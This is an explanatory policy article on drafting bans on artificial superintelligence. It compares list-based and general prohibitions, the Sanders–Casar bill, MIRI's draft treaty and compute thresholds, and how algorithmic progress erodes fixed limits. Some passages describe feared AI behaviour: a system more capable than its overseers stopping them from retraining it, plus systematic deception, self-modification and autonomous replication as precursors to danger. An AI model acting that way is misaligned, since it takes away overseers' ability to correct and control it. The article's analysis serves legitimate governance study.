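# Bans on building dangerous AI and the development methods they do not name

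## The argument that no list of bans can be complete

A ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be a law or treaty that forbids building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI, along with some AI researchers, argue for such a ban or for a halt close to one. Drafters must decide which acts to forbid, and they usually list training runs above a certain size, certain lines of research, or certain capabilities. Some supporters of a ban think such a list will always be incomplete because nobody can name a method that nobody has invented yet, so they want a broader rule to cover what the list misses. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how developers make AI systems.

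### How developers build a model

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train these networks instead of programming their behaviour line by line. They give the network a passage of text, have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), measure the error, and adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of such predictions, the network can write, program and answer questions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and, by trial and error, on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems.

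Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A standard language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute appeals to people who want something measurable because a run of that size occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks, in buildings that are hard to hide.

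The count of training operations does not measure how efficiently a developer uses them. Efficiency depends partly on algorithms, including the structure of the network, the procedure for correcting its parameters, and the order of the training stages. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less training compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Efficiency also depends on the data. A developer can train on internet text, problems written by experts, or the answers of another, usually stronger, model. This last method, distillation, can give a small model skills that would have taken far more compute to train from scratch.

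A system's performance can also improve after training has ended if it uses more compute for inference, which means running the trained model to get answers. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a model that writes out pages of reasoning before it answers uses much more compute on each question, and it often does better on hard problems as a result.

These ingredients can partly substitute for one another. A developer short of chips can look for a better algorithm or better data, or use more compute at inference. For the purposes of a ban, a development method is any way of producing a more capable AI system, whether it combines these ingredients or uses something no one has thought of.

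### Why some people want a ban

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". In public debate, the term overlaps with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do anything an individual human can. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants development halted, told the Clearer Thinking podcast that he thinks most of the biggest AI companies are on record as trying to build superintelligence, though some avoid the word.

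People who favour a ban worry mainly about control. Training adjusts parameters until the outputs look right, but it does not give the developer a readable account of what the system is aiming at. The developer can watch a weak system for bad behaviour and retrain it, but a system better than its overseers at planning, persuasion and computer security might stop them from doing so. Hendrycks and his co-authors also worry that an AI breakthrough could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. Some opponents of a ban doubt that ASI is near, others think a ban would throw away large benefits, and others accept the danger but expect more from technical safety work than from law.

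### A list and a general prohibition

A swimming pool sign can give a list of prohibitions, such as "No running, no diving, no glass bottles," or a general prohibition, such as "Do nothing that endangers other swimmers." The list names each forbidden act, so a swimmer can check her own conduct against it without asking anyone. The general prohibition forbids a result, however someone causes it.

Now a boy arrives with a motorised underwater scooter, which did not exist when the manager painted the sign. The list does not ban it, but the general prohibition might, and he cannot be certain until the lifeguard decides. A different lifeguard might decide differently. Many pools put up both rules, so that the list settles the common cases easily and the general prohibition covers things the list missed, such as the scooter. If the lifeguard gets there late, someone has a bruised leg and the manager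 adds scooters to the sign.

### The exchange of September 2025

The argument for adding a general clause to an ASI ban was made most clearly in an online discussion. On 20 September 2025, Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who does legal research for AI safety projects, published *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. She objected to proposals that would ban whatever might lead to human extinction, and argued instead for precise limits on the capabilities that come before the danger.

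In the thread beneath the post, a commenter answered her by comparing nuclear non-proliferation, the American ban on "assault weapons" and a future ban on superintelligence. The commenter used the gun ban as a warning, because its drafters wrote detailed specifications that, in the commenter's view, had little to do with reducing gun deaths. A superintelligence ban would succeed, the commenter argued, because the leaders of the United States and China had come to believe that a superintelligence nobody understands would probably kill them and their children. They would issue a long list of forbidden actions, backed by the threat of a joint military strike. If someone discovered a way to build a superintelligence that was not on the list, the leaders would say, "Yeah, that's forbidden, too."

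The commenter later added a parable in which a company announces that it is engineering an airborne version of Ebola. Its head of biosafety has just resigned in disgust at the laboratory's containment, and its lawyers plan to exploit every loophole in the regulations. The commenter thought a sensible regulator would first ask biologists and military advisers for the smallest response certain to contain the laboratory. If the lawyers then insisted that the company had technically complied, the regulator would try to have them disbarred. The regulator acts mainly on the belief that the laboratory is dangerous, and the wording of the regulations is secondary.

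The commenter replied that no one can simply write a better list, because the key details of how to build a superintelligence are still unknown. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein could see that nuclear fission was dangerous, but they could not have proposed detailed rules for centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate out the kind of uranium a bomb needs.

The history of nuclear weapons partly supports this argument. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* (2023) quotes the letter of August 1939 that Szilard prepared and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt. The letter describes a chain reaction "in a large mass of uranium" as almost certain to become possible in the immediate future. If Roosevelt had asked the two men what to forbid, they could have named large stocks of uranium but not plutonium, which chemists at Berkeley identified only in early 1941 and which was used in the bomb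 that destroyed Nagasaki. Nor could they have named the centrifuge design that later spread from country to country, which dates from the 1950s.

But Einstein urged Roosevelt to speed up American research, not to seek a ban, and the same essay quotes the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov writing to Stalin in April 1942 to argue for work on uranium. Both leaders came to take the danger seriously, and both countries built the bomb. The controls that states later agreed on relied heavily on lists and quantities, because by then physicists knew that every nuclear weapon needs fissile material and that this material is hard to make in secret. The comparison therefore supports the claim that people can recognise a danger well before they can list the ways of creating it, but it gives no reason to think that a general ban would have held in 1939.

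### The premises, and what would count against them

The commenter never set the reasoning out formally. It comes apart into three premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody knows all the development methods that could produce ASI.
2. People who want to build ASI have reasons to look for methods that the list leaves out.
3. A single success may be irreversible.
4. Therefore a list of prohibitions needs something behind it, either a general prohibition or a shared understanding among those in power of what makes the process dangerous.

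Hardly anyone would deny the first premise, but people disagree about how much it matters. If every route to ASI requires the same scarce input, a ban on that input would be complete in practice, even if its drafters had never heard of most of the routes. Nuclear weapons, for example, all require fissile material. The commenter described two possible worlds. In one, ASI requires training runs 10 or 1,000 times larger than those of 2025, and governments can prevent it by controlling data centres. In the other, ASI comes about the way "reasoning models" did. OpenAI announced o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. By the commenter's count, university researchers could add similar reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000 about four months later.

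Evidence against the first premise would be a proof, or a long and consistent experimental record, that no algorithm reaches dangerous capability below some known amount of compute. No accepted theory establishes such a minimum. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that the minimum for running an intelligent system could be low. But this is little guide to how much compute it takes to find such a system, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to do so.

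The best support for the second premise comes from Hernández, although she draws a different conclusion from it. She points out in her post that multinational companies routinely pay far less tax than legislators intended, and have audited books to prove they did so legally. She guesses that they escape perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to achieve. She expects company lawyers to approach an AI ban the same way, mapping its grey areas and advising on how to get round it, especially if the only penalty is a fine that the company can treat as a cost of doing business. She offers no data for the 80% figure, which is an impression from practice, but the incentive she describes is real.

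This premise would be weaker if a ban on some comparably valuable product had led firms to leave the field, even though they could have moved to a near substitute that the ban did not mention. Penalties might have that effect if they fell on executives personally, or if investors refused to fund anything close to what the ban covers. That would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because researchers look for cheaper ways to train models for commercial reasons, and one of them could find an unlisted route to ASI without trying to evade the ban.

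The argument depends most on its third premise. Legislators often work with incomplete lists and amend them when they miss something, as the pool manager did with the scooter. Hernández makes a related point about vague definitions. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic, but society can withstand the error. The commenter's argument requires that there be no such second chance. The commenter assumed this "for the sake of argument", along with a real chance of superintelligence within 20 years and only weak tools for giving it the right goals.

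The argument would be weaker if there were a reliable way to contain or correct a system more capable than its overseers. A reader in the thread who opposed an AGI ban thought it quite possible that this technical problem, though hard, would prove easier than stopping companies from abusing the rules. The argument would also be weaker if there were a long and visible gap between the first alarming system and one that nobody can stop, because lawmakers could use that time to add the new method to the list. Another reader, who thought only ASI is deadly, put "pretty good odds" on its being enough to fine a company out of existence after it had built AGI, provided that the authorities detected it and enforced the law strictly. But the same reader conceded that one of the biggest risks of AGI is that someone will use it to build ASI. If that happened, the gap might be short.

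Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a list could be backed by something other than a general prohibition. One participant in the thread proposed treating every system as AGI unless it was a "Verifiably Incapable System", with an approval procedure for new designs. This would be a list of approved methods, with everything else forbidden. An objector asked whether one would also define a nuclear weapon as anything not verifiably free of nuclear material, which would include a glass of tap water. The reply was that some exemptions are easy. Nothing built to a 1925 design is a nuclear weapon, because nobody had them then, and neither is anything lighter than the smallest critical mass, the least amount of material that sustains a chain reaction. But nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI, and an experiment to find it might itself cause an accident.

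The conclusion offers two candidates, a general clause or a conviction held by two governments. A drafter can write the clause quickly but cannot make the governments hold the conviction, which is what the commenter was relying on. Hernández replied that a ban relying on conviction would fail because company lawyers would look for loopholes in whatever the signed text said.

The commenter acknowledged the proposal's limits. If ASI requires enormous training runs, the commenter wanted governments to cap them immediately and permanently. If an algorithm that needs little computing power is enough, the commenter's only advice was "Hug your kids." In that second case, a list of bans would miss the most and a general prohibition would have the most to cover. But a clause against unlisted methods would help only if someone could detect the work and stop it.

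## Choosing what to prohibit

A drafter can ban an outcome, certain system capabilities, training above a set amount of compute, or a kind of research, or can direct the ban at the companies that do the work. The choice determines how early the ban takes effect and how much its drafters must know about methods that do not exist yet. Most real texts use more than one of these approaches.

### Banning an outcome

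In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the work. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, support it. The *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office to stop the construction of new AI data centres, quotes the statement among its reasons.

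Because the statement names no method, it covers new ones too. It is also short enough for people who disagree about most of AI policy to sign. But a company could not tell from it when an ordinary training run becomes a forbidden one, because developers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A legislature that agreed with the signatories' demand would still have to write the rule.

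Hernández, the lawyer whose post began the September 2025 exchange, criticized a cruder version of this approach, a ban on whatever might lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, she argues that a rule triggered by extinction would apply only when nobody is left to enforce it. A reader objected that most proposals they had heard limit compute or chips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips. Hernández conceded that she had probably described the proposals too broadly and said she had meant the language campaigners use in outreach.

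Her objection is also weaker against a rule that forbids the capacity to cause the outcome. Dangerous driving is an offence whether or not the driver hits anyone, and a ban on superintelligence could work the same way. The most prominent American bill is an attempt to do this.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both went to committee, and neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

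The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. According to the sponsors' announcement, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the term covers any AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance" in "most domains". It also covers any AI powerful enough to destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

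The wording about disempowerment defines a banned system by what it could do, so a court would not have to wait for a disaster. But a prosecutor would have to prove that a system which has never destroyed anything could destroy humanity, and the most convincing test would be too dangerous to run. If the case were brought before training, there would be no system to examine.

The wording about human performance avoids that problem because it does not depend on what the system would do with its abilities, but it is hard to decide where to put the line. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, put it lower. It covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A lawyer could argue that chatbots on sale in 2026 already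 qualify. The words "exceeds" and "most domains" probably exclude them, though this depends on how one counts domains and whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

The sponsors also wanted the ban to apply before a system reached either level. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Casar told journalists that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

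A new development method would not escape these provisions simply by being new, but the provisions risk covering too much. A program that bluffs at poker deceives humans, and a coding assistant that rewrites its own settings arguably modifies its own functions. If courts read the words literally, the ban covers a good deal of harmless software, while a narrow reading gives companies room to argue that the ban does not cover their systems.

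For advanced systems short of superintelligence, the bill sets a threshold based on training compute. It would pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet released. The head of the department would adjust the threshold every year. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell these systems (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

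Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. The sponsors promise the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* mentions companies losing authorisation to operate and forfeiting the intellectual property and assets involved.

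These penalties are much harsher than the fines Hernández expected, and the sponsors would apply them to attempts to "circumvent" the ban as well as to violations. But recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, and a developer using an unfamiliar method could claim, perhaps truthfully, not to have known what it would produce. Hernández wanted strict liability, under which a prosecutor need not prove what the developer knew or intended.

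The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants a pause and a ban at the top of her party's agenda. But President Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", and the new majorities are too small to override a veto without Republican votes.

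### Hernández's case for measurable precursors

Hernández would instead identify the measurable conditions that come before the danger, prohibit them, and hold developers strictly liable for violations. Her candidates include autonomous replication (a system copying itself to other computers without help), the ability to acquire resources at scale, and systematic deception. She offers these as illustrations, not formal proposals.

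Hernández thinks vague wording fails because companies will "Goodhart" it, a verb named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. A company would meet the formal requirements while building systems that come close to the prohibited ones. She fears that drafters will copy Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which forbids companies to sell, deploy or use certain systems, such as those that manipulate people or score them on their social behaviour. She is right that the article does not cover internal development and relies mainly on fines, although the maximum fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, would hurt most companies.

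She gives three examples to show that law can act earlier. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has broken in. A European manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every possible care. In the United States, supplying restricted software abroad without a licence is an offence regardless of intent.

All three support her view that a law can work without proof of intent, although American prosecutors must prove wilfulness to win a criminal conviction under export law. They give less support to her demand for precision. The European data protection regulation requires security "appropriate to the risk", which is about as vague as the wording she criticises, and product liability compensates people after they have suffered damage. Export control is the closest match because it relies on detailed lists of controlled goods. Officials have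 to keep revising those lists as new goods appear, and an ASI ban would face the same difficulty with new methods.

Her main model is nuclear arms control. She writes that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete things: tests of any yield, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and delivery systems that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. The weight and range figures are real, but none of them comes from a treaty ban.

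The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency uses these figures to plan inspections, and a state may hold far more as long as inspectors can account for it. Japan has no nuclear weapons but keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, or about a thousand significant quantities.

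The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that exporting governments set up in 1987. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting missiles above those limits. The regime is not a treaty, and it does not stop members from building such missiles for themselves.

The ban on tests comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force. The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not specify a yield. The governments that negotiated it have explained that they meant "zero yield".

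Governments can agree on exact limits, and there are better examples of this than the ones Hernández chose. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, and in 1987 they banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. In Hernández's examples, a treaty forbids something in general words and inspectors use numbers to help decide where to look. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to manufacture them, without specifying a quantity of plutonium.

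Deception is also hard to measure because it has no unit, unlike plutonium, which an inspector can weigh. Developers look for dangerous capabilities with evaluations, tests in which people try to get a model to do something harmful under controlled conditions. If the model doesn't do it, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right instructions. A new method could also produce a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. And a company has to train the system before testing it, which may be too late if the system is dangerous enough.

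One participant in the thread suggested starting with a deliberately overbroad rule that allows only AI that obviously poses no threat of extinction. Regulators would then narrow it as they learned more. Hernández agreed that waiting for a perfect definition was too risky. A broad starting rule would err toward safety, but it would forbid many useful systems at first, and their makers would lobby against it.

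### Limiting training compute

If a ban uses a compute threshold, a company can calculate whether the ban applies before it starts training. AI laws already use these thresholds, but only to impose duties.

| Text | Training compute | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | above 10²² FLOP | Developer needs approval and accepts monitoring |
| MIRI draft agreement | above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
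| EU AI Act | above 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with extra safety duties |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ operations or more, adjusted yearly | Pause, then a charter requirement |
| California's SB 53 | above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident-reporting duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident-reporting duties |

The EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below that threshold.

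SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay below the limit by splitting one training process into stages. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models made by distillation from a model above the limit, if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. The drafters knew that distillation needs less compute and named it in the bill, but they could not name methods they did not know about.

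*Training Compute Thresholds* by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) is the standard defence of these thresholds. It argues that compute tracks capability, and therefore risk, better than other simple measures do. Developers can estimate compute in advance, outsiders can check it, and a high threshold exempts small companies because large amounts of compute are expensive. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and to decide on restrictions by other means. They do not claim that compute measures danger. The EU law works more or less as they propose, whereas a ban at a fixed number uses compute alone to decide what is prohibited.

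Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), replied that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and argued that policymakers were relying on predictions researchers cannot make about what emerges at each scale. If governments use thresholds at all, she recommended that they update them as the field changes and combine compute with other indicators of risk. Both papers predate reasoning models, which use a lot of compute during inference, making training compute a less complete guide to risk.

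A compute limit covers an unknown method only if that method needs a great deal of training compute. Distillation, heavier use of inference and better algorithms can all let developers reach a given capability while keeping training compute below the limit.

### Restricting research as well

A ban that covers compute but not research leaves people free to look for methods that need less compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes restricting both. This draft agreement, from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the most detailed plans for an international ban.

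The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other powerful states could join the council later, and the coalition would try to bring in as many countries as possible. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on them. The drafters want few parties to have a say over amendments so that the agreement can change quickly if someone discovers a method it does not cover. Countries that stayed outside would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If members caught anyone working towards ASI, they would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the work. The restrictions would last until the danger had passed, perhaps for decades.

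MIRI's draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must get approval and accept monitoring, and below 10²² neither is required. These limits are low. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the level at which the ban starts but below the thresholds in the EU, California and New York laws and in the Sanders–Casar bill. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They chose a conservative limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. The draft would still let people use existing models.

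The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training runs typically achieve perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A group that secretly kept the largest permitted cluster could therefore do some training that ought to be monitored, but would need years for a single run of the forbidden size.

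The limits on research cover work that "advances toward artificial superintelligence or endangers the agreement's verifiability". The drafters give three reasons for them. Steady improvement in algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed compute limit, and a sudden improvement could do so with little warning. An approach other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which current AI depends, might also succeed with far less compute. They write that the agreement "would not be robust" to this. The restrictions would begin with certain kinds of machine-learning research and could expand to other approaches if those looked likely to lead to artificial superintelligence.

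Whoever decides what looks likely therefore has the hardest job. The draft does have a stricter rule for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. A novel algorithm would count as evidence of forbidden research even if nobody had written a ban on it. Inspectors would not make this check below 10²² FLOP. A new method that needed less compute than that would break the agreement only if it fell under the research restrictions, and officials would have to find out about it.

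Scher and his co-authors admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They promise explicit exemptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Exempt research will be hard to separate from restricted research, because a better way of training a model of proteins may also be a better way of training a language model. A research ban can cover new methods earlier than any of the other approaches, since it applies while a method is still an idea. It therefore also restricts people who have not built anything and may not know what their idea could be used for.

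### Regulating the developer

A law can also regulate a company regardless of which model or method it is working on. Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They propose oversight rather than a ban, with special rules for the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, identified by something like their annual spending on AI research and development. They think compute thresholds for individual models are becoming a poor guide, partly because of reasoning models. They also point out that many risks come from how a company operates, including how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release.

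SB 53 applies its duties partly by company size. The heaviest fall on a "large frontier developer", which must have "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars", counting its affiliates. But a company becomes a frontier developer only by training, or starting to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that reached the same capability with less compute would escape the duties, whatever its revenue. The charter requirement in the Sanders–Casar bill has the same weakness because it also depends on a compute threshold. A spending test like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan favour would avoid this weakness.

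A ban that regulates developers can alert officials to an unfamiliar method earlier than one that limits compute or lists forbidden capabilities. According to Roll Call, the Sanders–Casar bill would make companies submit plans to the new department before they begin development. An official who reads such a plan can notice an unfamiliar method and ask about it, even if the method is on no list and uses little compute.

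The approach misses people outside the regulated companies. Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding the rules by moving a project to a subsidiary, but the company can still buy the results of an independent start-up. The cheaper a new method is, the more people could use it while spending too little to be regulated. A spending test aimed at the largest companies would not have covered the university researchers in the commenter's example, who cheaply added reasoning to an existing model. Such a test would cover the most likely builders of ASI if building it takes billions of dollars of chips and staff. If a better algorithm is enough, the builder could be a research group that regulators have had no reason to inspect.

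## Checking a compute limit against better algorithms

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and every country obeys it. Three years later, researchers have found better ways to train, so a legal run produces a more capable model than it would have when the treaty was signed. The limit is the same, but it now allows more than its drafters intended.

How long a compute limit blocks a given level of capability depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose the training compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of g each year. If g is 3, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, nine times the limit, will take 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after, when training it becomes legal.

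### Measuring the rate

The most direct way to estimate g is to pick a capability level, such as a score on a standard test, and plot the training compute of each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope gives g, the factor by which the required compute falls each year. But few models land near any one score, and the estimate depends heavily on which score the researcher picks. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, which makes g about 3. At 88% accuracy it halved every 0.67 months, which would make g about 250,000.

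Researchers can also fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with a known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that remains however large the model and data become, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying N and D by factors that grow by a fixed percentage every year, so a network built in 2020 performs like a somewhat larger network built in 2015. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, multiplying the two factors together gives the equivalent increase in compute.

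They fitted this to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That makes g about 2.7, which people usually round to 3, with an interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7), equal to about two years of average progress.

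These intervals are probably too narrow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by one of the people behind the 2024 estimate, gives the interval for g as 1.5 to 64 on updated data. The essay also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the statistical model treats every developer at a given date as equally skilled. Correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its value. The 2024 estimate also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later training that produced reasoning models.

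In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) studied newer systems, combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, they looked at families of models from one developer, estimated how much capability extra compute adds, and credited the rest of the improvement to algorithms and data. Their central estimate of g is 6, with intervals running from 2 to 50 across model families. They estimated the effect of compute from only 12 models, all in Meta's Llama series. Two other calculations in the paper put g at 10 and 20.

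The highest estimate comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, applied the graph method to models released between 2023 and 2025. His results for individual capability levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000× per year, with a median of 16× and an average, using his own weights, of about 60×. His overall estimate is 20× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

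A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer models use more compute at inference, which the method does not count. Both would make g look too high. But the critic agreed that 3 was too low for what Scher was measuring. In their forecasts for September 2026, Scher expected the compute needed to reach one benchmark score to fall 20-fold in a year, and the critic expected about 13-fold.

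Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce a capability with less compute after someone has reached it. Unlike the leader, these developers know the capability is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs. Frontier progress is how much the best available capability would improve through better algorithms alone, without more compute. It is harder to measure because the largest developers have kept increasing compute while improving their algorithms. A drafter needs the catch-up rate to estimate when a legal training run will match today's best models. If those models are not yet dangerous, the drafter also needs the frontier rate to judge how long the limit will prevent ASI.

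Work from 2026 has not narrowed the range much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts g at roughly 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6 for modern models but uses 3 in its own calculation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a baseline near 3, based on both training estimates and evidence on inference, where the price of a given score on hard science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. The Epoch AI essay, which counts all stages of training, gives a guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. A drafter could reasonably plan for any value from 3 to 10, but would have trouble ruling out 20.

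### What a fixed limit allows after a few years

If a law limits runs to L FLOP and algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a run at the limit after t years matches a run of L × g^t FLOP today. With L at 10²⁴ and g at 3, a legal run after three years matches one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is above the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the Sanders–Casar bill. With g at 6, it matches one of about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also above California's threshold.

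The same arithmetic applies to the small clusters that MIRI's draft lets people keep outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100 chips at 40% utilisation perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, a fifth of the 10²⁴ FLOP that the training run requires today. Better algorithms reduce the requirement to that level in about 1.5 years if g is 3, and in about 0.9 years if g is 6. A group with such a cluster would then need a year to train its model, so it would finish after about 2.5 years in the first case and 1.9 years in the second.

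The table adds other estimates, including a low one of 2.1 from work on whether progress depends on scale. Its last column covers runs of 10²² FLOP, the largest that MIRI's draft would allow without approval or monitoring.

| g | Source | A 10²⁴ run in three years matches this run today | Years until 16 H100s can match today's 10²⁴ run with a year of training | Years until a 10²² run matches today's 10²⁴ run |
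|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 10²⁷ | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 20 | MIRI Technical Governance Team | 8 × 10²⁷ | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The chip figures may be too cautious. In MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, 16 H100s take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year. That rate is consistent with chips running at 50% utilisation in a less precise number format, which doubles the operations an H100 can do per second. At that rate, the wait before the year of training can start falls to about 0.6 years if g is 3 and 0.4 years if g is 6.

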